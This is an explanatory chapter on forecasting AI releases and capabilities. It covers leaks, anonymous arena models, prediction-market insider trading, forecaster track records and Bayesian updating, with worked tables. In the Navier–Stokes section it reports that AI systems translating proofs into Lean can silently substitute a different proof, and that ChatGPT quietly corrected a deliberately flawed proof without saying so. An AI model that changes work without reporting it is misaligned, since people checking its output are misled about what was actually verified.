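The wording of a forecast also matters. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The forecast "a better Astra by 31 October" was therefore wrong, while "a better Astra by 30 November" was right. People would have disagreed about whether "GPT-6.1 by the end of the year" came true, because OpenAI did sell a smaller model called GPT-6.1 Sol.

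### Days ahead: models without names

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two unidentified models and vote for the better one. Developers use it to test unreleased models under invented names. In late April 2024 a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there, followed in early May by two with similar names. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May, and its staff confirmed that the model had been one of the three. In mid-August 2025 visitors noticed an unusually good image editor called "nano-banana". On 26 August Google revealed that it was Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

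People could try these two models about two weeks before they were announced, which makes unnamed models the best late sign for judging capability, as long as testers use tasks they care about and keep the answers. Guessing a model's name is less reliable. In 2024, many people thought gpt2-chatbot was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before launching Llama 4. If someone had counted each version as a sign of a separate system, nearly all would have been false alarms. The version Meta advertised in April 2025 ranked second on the site at the time, but the version people could download was different and ranked 32nd when the site tested it. Testers of an unnamed model therefore can't be sure that the public will get the same one.

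### Identifiers and leaks

Before a launch, a company has to add the new model's name to its apps, price lists and billing records, where outsiders sometimes find it. EconoTimes' *Codex Usage Records Surface ‘gpt-6.2-astra’ Identifier* (2026) described one such find on 6 November 2026, in the records of OpenAI's coding tool. The launch came 11 days later. Finding a name doesn't guarantee a launch, however. In March 2024 search engines briefly listed an OpenAI page about "GPT-4.5 Turbo", but the company never released a model with that name.

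Leaks to journalists give more detail, but the detail changes as others repeat it. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November that OpenAI might release new Astra and Sol models and a cybersecurity model as early as Friday the 6th. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2要来了* (2026), kept the word "might" and pointed out that the original didn't mention the number 6.2. The same day, 云头条's *OpenAI 明天将发布：下一代 Astra、Sol 系列模型* (2026) announced in its headline that OpenAI would release the models the next day, but none came out that Friday.

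The original leak was fairly good. It named both models in the launch and was right that they were close. But "as early as Friday" gives no latest date, so a launch on any later day would also have fit. A forecaster has to choose a deadline, such as the end of the month, before the outcome is known. Tracing each report to its origin also helps. Someone who counted the two Chinese articles and The Information as three signs would have been counting one set of anonymous sources three times.

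Rumours with a famous name attached may be worse than those from unnamed insiders. In October 2025 Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, told CNBC that GPT-6 would arrive by the end of the year. According to Digitpatrox, a technology site, the claim went viral and OpenAI denied it. The denial was accurate, since GPT-6 Astra came out the following September. (OpenAI did release GPT-5.2 that December, so a looser claim about "a new model" would have been right.)

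### Prices on prediction markets

On Polymarket, a betting site, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Many contracts are about when AI models will be released. A sudden rise in price may mean that traders have read a leak, or that one of them works at the company developing the model.

The evidence for insider trading is fairly strong. In December 2025, a few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information found that four of these accounts had made over $13,000 between them. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which found that 13 accounts with no previous activity bet a total of $309,486 before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025. All 13 had opened in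 the 40 hours before the launch.

In all, Unusual Whales considered 77 bets made by 60 accounts since March 2023 suspicious. OpenAI has also fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades. Google may have had a similar problem. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, a post on Dubach's personal blog, describes an account that made over $150,000 by correctly predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0, in November 2025.

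These are mostly stories about bets that won, which makes them hard for a forecaster to use. Unusual Whales looked at each account's age, trading history and bet sizes, which are sensible criteria because anyone can check them before the outcome. But when a new account makes a large bet and loses, the bet is much less likely to reach the news. Without a count of those losing bets, nobody can work out how often a large bet from a new account is followed by a launch. Polymarket's trades are public, though the traders' names aren't, so such a count is possible.

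Prediction market prices may also be becoming a weaker signal. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, has brought four cases over insider trading on these markets, one of them involving corporate information. The regulator has to show that the trader broke a duty to the source of the information. According to Katten's *Trading On Integrity* (2026), this leaves some cases unclear, and some exchanges have adopted stricter rules that don't require such a breach. If these measures deter employees from trading, prices will depend more on public leaks, and a forecaster who has already read the leak shouldn't count the price as extra evidence.

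Prediction markets can correctly forecast when a model will be released but misjudge how good it will be. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Polymarket traders had made OpenAI the clear favourite to have the top-rated model at the end of the month. OpenAI's price collapsed within hours as people saw the results, and Google became the favourite.

### A launch is not a capability

Most signs from the last few days before a launch help forecasters predict the date but hardly help them predict what the system can do. By 6 November, for example, a forecaster watching for GPT-6.2 Astra had a leak, an identifier and posts from people who said they were already testing the model. The posts reported by 凤凰网 praised its smooth animations and realistic physics, but OpenAI presented it as a model for demanding professional work. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*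 (Rojas, 2026), the company claims the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of such work, at less than a third of the cost.

ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. This part of the launch news matters more for future systems, but the early November signs did not hint at it.

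It's therefore worth keeping separate forecasts for the launch date and the capability, and deciding which one a sign should change. An identifier in a billing record should change only the date forecast. A prototype paper mostly affects the capability forecast, and an unnamed model that solves a forecaster's own test problems should change both. People who don't separate them tend to get more excited about a system as its launch approaches, even though they've learned nothing new about how good it is.

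### What the public sees late

A developer knows about a system long before anyone else does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023, after months of testing. Microsoft put it into Bing in February without naming it, so many people used GPT-4 for about five weeks without knowing.

This gap matters more when the company uses the model internally. A model that helps staff write code or run experiments can contribute to its successor before outsiders know it exists. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI mentioned rapid progress in its internal research and warned about the risks of developing and testing such models internally. Suppose a company uses a model for six months and then announces its release a month ahead. The public gets one month of warning instead of seven, and for the first six months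 the best public system is a poor guide to the best system that exists.

Accidents sometimes reveal unreleased models. The agent that reached a chatbot on 20 September was an internal research model, and outsiders learned of it only because OpenAI reported the incident. Such reports show what unreleased systems can do, but they rarely show when those systems will be available to customers.

New disclosure laws give forecasters more information about AI systems, but not necessarily any sooner. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but those summaries are exempt from public records requests.

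The EU's AI Act has similar limits. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The 90-day run on 100,000 chips calculated earlier would pass that point in about three days, so regulators could know about a model months before its release. The Commission has to publish a list of such models, but the Act doesn't set a deadline for adding each one.

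The frameworks are the most useful part for a forecaster because they set out in advance what a company must do at each level of risk. This helps a reader recognise an important sentence, such as OpenAI's 1 September statement about Astra's safeguards.

### A tracking sheet

A forecaster should fill in the first five columns on the day a sign appears and not change them afterwards. The last column should be filled in when the event happens or the deadline passes. The rows below illustrate the sheet with cases from this section, using deadlines that were chosen after the events.

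| Sign | Date seen | Source | Expected event | Deadline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst's claim on television | October 2025 | Digitpatrox | OpenAI releases GPT-6 | 31 December 2025 | False alarm |
| Bets from a few accounts | December 2025 | The Information | OpenAI releases a new language model | 13 December 2025 | Hit, 11 December |
| Altman expects High cyber level soon | 23 January 2026 | CISO Marketplace | OpenAI releases a model at that level | 28 February 2026 | Hit, 5 February |
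| Possible Critical cyber capability | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Some outside customers can use Astra | 30 September 2026 | Hit, 3 September |
| Large training run restarts | 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI releases a better Astra | 31 October 2026 | False alarm |
| Headline promising a launch tomorrow | 5 November 2026 | 云头条 | OpenAI releases new Astra and Sol models | 6 November 2026 | False alarm |
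| Leak about a cybersecurity model | 5 November 2026 | 凤凰网 | OpenAI releases a separate cybersecurity model | 31 December 2026 | Open |
| Identifier in Codex records | 6 November 2026 | EconoTimes | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | 30 November 2026 | Hit, 17 November |

The sheet's four hits and three false alarms don't give a success rate, because the examples were easy to find and their outcomes were already known. To calculate one, a forecaster would need to record every sign they saw over a year or so, including the dull ones, and work out a separate rate for each kind, since a developer's threshold warning and a viral rumour have little in common.

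Deadlines need the same discipline. Moving the deadline for the training run to 30 November would turn a false alarm into a hit, and after the event it's easy to find a reason to allow a few more weeks. Forecasters can avoid this temptation by using a standard period for each kind of sign, such as 30 days for an identifier and 60 days for a threshold warning.

The sheet also needs a row for every notable system that arrived without a sign, with "none" in the first column. Otherwise a forecaster can learn how often a sign leads to a launch, but not how often launches come without one. The forecaster needs both to calculate a likelihood ratio, which measures how much a sign should change a probability. When two rows share an origin, as the two Chinese reports do, the forecaster can note this in the source column to avoid treating them as independent.

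## Whose forecasts to rely on

A tracking sheet takes a year or more to produce usable rates. Until then, a forecaster can use predictions from people who already have a record. AI researchers, superforecasters, AI enthusiasts and AI systems have all made dated forecasts that we can now check. Their accuracy has depended at least as much on the kind of question as on who answered it.

### Benchmark scores

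The first large forecasting contest on AI benchmarks shows how badly wrong careful people can be. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up four questions on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Each question asked for the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark by 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
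| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters didn't expect 50% until 2025. Even that seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt. The miss looks slightly worse than it was, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, and Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast MATH scores for 2026 without that limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by then.

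Robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate attempts to fool a system, was the only area in the contest where progress was slow. Forecasters who had raised all their forecasts would have done worse in that area.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, with the surprise calculated from them. (QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.)

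| Benchmark | Experts | Surprise | Superforecasters | Surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 2.2 bits | 9.3% | 3.4 bits |
| MMLU | 25% | 2.0 bits | 7.2% | 3.8 bits |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 1.2 bits | 20.1% | 2.3 bits |

The superforecasters were more surprised on every row, by more than one bit. General improvements in language models raised all three scores, so the three misses aren't independent. The jump on MATH had been public for most of the tournament, so the participants had recent evidence of how quickly such scores can rise.

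Forecasts for 2025 were much better. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, surveyed 421 people around the start of that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what had happened by December.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
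| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

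The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but the highest known score was then 66.3%. It later corrected that figure to 72.6%, which makes the miss nearly 13 percentage points.

Among the benchmarks, the forecast for Cybench was the furthest off, and it was too low. Of the few dozen respondents who explained their reasoning, some hadn't extrapolated from existing scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because doing so would bring scrutiny, but the companies reported them anyway. For SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected too high a score, reasoning that developers optimise for the test and that scores climb quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Both points were true, but the score was 7 points below the forecast.

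Some answers also show that respondents hadn't looked closely at the test. Several people forecast a score above the highest possible average on the seven RE-Bench tasks, which is about 1.82.

### What a self-selected sample can show

AI Digest recruited its respondents through posts on X and its own newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of that group had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. We therefore can't use the survey to infer what AI researchers in general expected, let alone what the public did.

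A survey's forecasts can be accurate even if its respondents aren't a representative sample. If the next survey draws on the same kind of people, the 2025 results are a fair guide to how well they'll forecast the same kind of question. But 2025 was only one year, and people who always expect fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast.

Epoch AI split its sample to check whether people's timelines for human-level machines affected how well they forecast. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if the sample had contained real sceptics, since 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040.

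A panel chosen for its expertise did worse on a similar question later in the year. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

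The experts appear to have been off by five years, but a reader's comment under the institute's article gives a reason to take that figure less literally. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The previous leaders had each solved a different one, for a total of three. With so few problems, a system that solves a third of such problems on average could easily score from 13% to 53% on a given set. The experts' forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was still too low, but it is uncertain by how much.

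### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

Superforecasters did badly on AI in the 2022 tournament, but over all 38 questions they were about as accurate as the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The gap between the most and least accurate tournament groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. A separate sample of educated members of the public did far worse than both superforecasters and experts.

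The experts' advantage over the superforecasters on AI may come partly from optimism about technology they work on, and not only from knowing more about it. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. In LEAP, the two groups usually agree, but when they don't, the experts again tend to predict more progress.

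In both groups, individual members failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works very well for whether a country will use a nuclear weapon next year, but very badly for scores on MATH. The result is still useful as a test, because someone whose forecast differs from the trend should be able to explain why.

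The revenue trend in the AI Digest survey was itself hard to read. The starting figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the three companies were already at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year, which would bring $6.4 billion to at most $19 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore explains a small part of the forecasting error, and most of it came from revenue growing nearly five times in one year.

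### Whether and when a milestone will be reached

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers is also history, and old enough to score. Levermore (2023) did so for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, using the researchers' median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each of the 32 milestones. By his reading of those dates, about nine milestones should have become feasible by early 2023. He judged that ten had, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because many of the judgements were debatable. (He didn't count StarCraft, for example, although DeepMind's system had beaten a professional.)

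The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if their dates had been 1.5 times further away (about 0.27) or 1.5 times closer (about 0.29). So, contrary to what people usually say about AI researchers, they were about right on the overall pace of progress.

They were less good at saying which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 29% chance would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the researchers did with 32 separate forecasts. They did know something about the order, since Levermore got a worse score, 0.31, when he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random. But they were more confident about the differences than their knowledge justified. (Levermore's method also rounds most probabilities down, which costs the researchers a little.)

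The researchers gave eight milestones at least an even chance of arriving in the period he scored, and four did. They expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language. The four that did not arrive were winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry. Six milestones they considered less likely arrived early, including transcribing speech as well as people do and writing simple Python programs.

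The same survey asked about an AI that comes up with theorems and proves them at the level of the best mathematicians. The median researcher gave that a 10% chance within ten years, or by 2026, and a 50% chance within fifty.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

LEAP asked a related question about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that were unsolved when the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000 and for which it offers $1 million per solution. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of them or substantially help to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports an estimate of 60% by 2040, and Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports 20% by 2030.

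Less than a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a fluid can develop a singularity, where the speed in the equations becomes infinite in finite time. In the proof an outside force pushes the fluid, which Clay's statement of the problem allows.

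On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained open. Up to 10,000 copies ran at once for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said afterwards, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Specialists in fluid equations had also long been wrong about the answer. Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed these equations had a singularity, and that results on a simpler set of equations had begun to change opinions from 2013.

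OpenAI published the proof in two versions, one written and one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't match. For example, one estimate in the written proof needs four more derivatives of a function than it controls, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean may replace it with a different one without reporting the change. When the three mathematicians gave ChatGPT a deliberately wrong proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial, it returned a correct Lean proof with the error fixed.

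Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check can't show that OpenAI's written proof is right, but they don't say the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore looks sound, but people still need to check the written argument.

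The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and won general acceptance. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize. In late 2026, mathematicians still hadn't verified the proof as confidently as a later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*.

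Credit for the solution is also disputed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as a question of trust in AI companies' tools. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, with drafts stored in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of this work before the pair published it. The dispute hardly affects LEAP's forecast, because the question also counts substantial help from AI, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI too.

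If the result counts, the surprise is 0.7 bits on the 2040 question and 2.3 bits on the 2030 one, but neither figure accounts for the timing. Spreading the 20% chance evenly over the period to the end of 2030 would give the first year about 4%, making the surprise about 4.6 bits. The experts probably gave that year even less, since their two forecasts imply that success becomes more likely over time.

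If the question requires Clay's acceptance, no solution can count before late 2028. If it doesn't, LEAP's answer no longer depends on Navier–Stokes alone. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he made with the company's Claude model. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof.

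Experts' guesses about what remains are still vague. OpenAI's model has also proved half of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the equations of particle physics, to the satisfaction of five physicists the company asked to check it. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem, guesses that the other half is "pretty far off", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. He gave no date, so his guess can't be scored for accuracy.

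### AI systems as forecasters

The evidence so far is mostly against relying on an AI for forecasts about science because it can prove theorems. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, published in May 2026, Wu, Lu and colleagues built questions from 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. They tested six models on advances from after each model's training data ended.

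The models were good at recognising how an advance would come about. Given a problem and four possible approaches, GPT-5.4 79% of the time picked the one that had worked, against 25% for guessing. But the models were poor at predicting whether a described advance would happen at all. On a mix of real and altered advances, no model got more than 53% right, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. Letting the models search for information from before the cutoff helped but didn't remove the problem.

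All six models also gave dates that were too late on average, by nine and a half months in GPT-5.4's case. Part of this may be because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly spread the possible dates over 2025 to 2030 would look late. LLaMA 3.3 gave the best dates but was the worst of the six at picking approaches, which is hard to explain if the date scores measure insight into science.

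Professional forecasters still beat bots in live contests on general questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly Metaculus tournaments, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, in which bots trailed the platform's professionals by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points. The margins of error are around ten points, so these figures show that the gap hadn't closed, but not that it was growing. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that ten professionals again beat the leading bots in spring 2026, on 99 shared questions.

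Claims that AI has caught up come from other kinds of test. Some studies ask a model about events that have already happened, so the answer can leak in through the training data or a web search. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench avoids this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. It takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of data such as share prices. In July 2026 the institute claimed that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench.

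Dominus (2026) points out in *The copier line* that forecasters answering the market questions see the market's current price, so a model can do well by copying it. As of 11 August, none of the 527 people and systems tested had beaten that price by more than luck could explain, and 442 had done worse. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean little more than staying close to the market. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions with known outcomes are mostly short-term ones drawn from the databases. Such questions, like predicting next week's share price, give a model little practice for forecasting an advance like AlphaFold.

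These results come from models that newer ones have since surpassed, and forecasting ability could improve quickly. For now, an AI system is more useful for listing the ways an advance could happen than for estimating how likely it is.

### Combining several forecasts

A forecaster can use the median of a group's forecasts instead of picking one person. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' answers was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. It was probably more accurate than assuming no change, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

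The median is the middle answer. The main alternative for probabilities is to average the log-odds, which keeps information about how far apart people are. To do this, convert each probability to log-odds, in the same way as the benchmark scores earlier, take the average L, and convert back:

combined probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose three people forecast whether an AI system will pass the test for hour-long playable worlds before 2029, and they say 5%, 10% and 60%. Their log-odds are −2.94, −2.20 and 0.41. The average is −1.58, which converts back to 17%. The median forecast is 10%. The table shows what happens when one of them changes their forecast.

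| Forecasts | Median | Average of log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, 10%, 60% | 10% | 17% |
| 5%, 10%, 90% | 10% | 27% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 60% | 10% | 5% |

Neither change affects the median. That helps in an open survey, where an extreme answer may be a joke or a misplaced decimal point, but it hurts in a small group of people who have thought about the question, because the person at 90% may have read a paper the others missed.

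Averaging log-odds also guarantees that, whichever way the question resolves, the surprise of the combined forecast is no greater than the average surprise of the individual forecasts. If the worlds pass the test, the surprise of the three original forecasts is 4.3, 3.3 and 0.7 bits, an average of 2.8. The log-odds average gives 2.5 bits, while the median gives 3.3. A plain average of the probabilities has the same guarantee, but it barely changes when a forecast moves from 1% to 0.1%. The drawback of averaging log-odds is its sensitivity to extreme confidence. A single answer of 0% makes the average 0%, so it's wise to limit answers to between 1% and 99% unless someone has good evidence for going further.

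No formula for combining forecasts helps when they are all wrong in the same direction. Combining the experts' 21.4% on MATH with the superforecasters' 9.3% gives 14%, which is less accurate than the experts' forecast alone. Combining works best when the forecasts come from different evidence or methods, such as a trend line, a specialist's view of the next technique, and a superforecaster's base rate.

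### Matching the forecaster to the question

The table gives a starting point for each kind of question. Its choices are based on a few tournaments and surveys, so a forecaster with a good record on a topic should trust that record more than the table.

| Question | Start with | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A benchmark score within a year or so | The trend, then the median of people who follow the test | An out-of-date starting score |
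| The first time AI does something new | Specialists in the task and in AI, combined by log-odds | Too little probability on early dates |
| Costs and uptake of a technology | Superforecasters, checked against the trend | Experts' optimism about their own field |
| AI companies' revenue | The latest growth rate, with a wide range | Assuming that growth will slow soon |
| Public opinion | No change | Expecting the public to notice what specialists notice |
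| Which technique will succeed | Specialists, with an AI system to suggest candidates | Mistaking a plausible method for a likely one |

Nobody has a useful track record on questions that reach decades ahead. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their forecasts of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Someone who was right about MATH has earned some trust on next year's benchmarks, but their date for human-level AI still has to be judged on the arguments for it.

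## Turning the evidence into a probability and revising it

A forecaster has to combine a base rate, a few signs and other people's forecasts into one probability. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. The arithmetic is quick, but for a notable AI system most of the inputs are guesses. Applying the rule to DALL-E 2 and AlphaFold 2 shows how much those guesses affect the result.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

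The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 75% chance is odds of 3, and a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. When new evidence comes in,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the event is coming, divided by how probable it is if the event isn't. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

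A forecaster can calculate the ratio from a tracking sheet with enough rows. Suppose she finds that outsiders spotted a model's name in the month before 9 of 12 launches, and also in 4 of 40 months that were not followed by a launch. The ratio is (9/12)/(4/40) = 7.5. If she had given a launch next month a 20% chance, spotting a name raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.9, a probability of 65%. If no one spots a name, the ratio is (3/12)/(36/40) = 0.28, and her forecast drops to about 6%.

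Nobody has counts like these for systems that appear once every few years, so the forecaster has to estimate both probabilities. The inputs in the next two examples are illustrative, and someone choosing them today already knows the outcomes and can easily pick flattering ones.

### A better image generator than GLIDE

In January 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI published GLIDE, our forecaster asks whether any developer will publish a text-to-image system by the end of the year whose pictures people clearly prefer to GLIDE's, both for realism and for how well they match the caption.

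She judges that a new system clearly overtook the best existing one in two of the previous five years. That gives a base rate of 40%, or odds of 0.67. Then she goes through the signs.

| Evidence | Probability if a better system is coming | Probability if not | Ratio | Odds so far | Forecast so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | – | – | – | 0.67 | 40% |
| GLIDE's larger network drew better pictures than its smaller one | 75% | 25% | 3 | 2.0 | 67% |
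| A public collection of 400 million captioned pictures | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 75% |
| OpenAI kept the full GLIDE private | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 71% |

The size comparison gets the largest ratio because it measures the quality she is asking about, and nothing in it suggests that GLIDE was near a limit. The captioned pictures matter less because they only make it possible for more groups to try. OpenAI's caution slightly lowers the probability, because a developer with a better system might not publish it.

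She could easily find more signs. Dhariwal and Nichol had published their way of steering diffusion models in May 2021, and Ho and Salimans had introduced classifier-free guidance the same year. If she gives each of those papers a ratio of 3 as well, the odds rise to 21.6 and the forecast to 96%. But GLIDE combines those two ideas. Anyone who has read the GLIDE paper already expects the earlier papers to exist, whether or not a better system is coming, so once she has counted GLIDE their ratio is close to 1. The correct rule for two signs is

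combined ratio = ratio for the first sign × ratio for the second sign, given the first

and the inflated 96% comes from ignoring the last three words. The base rate can cause the same trouble. If GLIDE is the reason she counted 2021 as one of her two good years, she can't also use "OpenAI made a big advance last year" as a sign.

DALL-E 2 wouldn't have settled her question, since it only tied with GLIDE on realism. Google's Imagen probably did in May, because people preferred it to DALL-E 2 on both criteria. With her forecast of 71%, her surprise was 0.5 bits. If she had counted related signs separately and forecast 96%, it would have been 0.07 bits, and the mistake would have looked like skill. If no better system had appeared, the same mistake would have raised her surprise from 1.8 bits to 4.5. Because this mistake lowers a forecaster's surprise slightly when the predicted event happens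 and raises it by almost three bits when it doesn't, it can go unnoticed for as long as the predicted events keep happening.

The next table varies the two inputs that matter most and leaves the other two ratios alone.

| Base rate | Ratio of 1.5 for the size comparison | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 31% | 47% | 64% |
| 40% | 55% | 71% | 83% |
| 60% | 73% | 84% | 92% |

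Sensible people could have disagreed by 60 percentage points here, so the 71% estimate is not precise to the nearest point. But seven of the nine combinations come out above 50%, so a forecaster who found the GLIDE paper should have leaned towards yes.

She also has to revise the forecast when nothing happens. If the 71% for the year assumed the same chance of a new system in each month that began without one, and none has arrived by 1 July, the chance for the remaining six months is 1 − √0.29, or about 46%. People often forget this update because no news prompts it.

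### A median above 90 at CASP14

Suppose someone in mid-2020 asked whether the winning team's median GDT_TS over all targets would be above 90 at the end of the year. No team had managed this in the thirteen contests held since 1994. A base rate of 0 in 13 would imply that it can't happen, so forecasters often add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure (Laplace's rule). That gives 1/15, or 6.7%, which is odds of 1 to 14.

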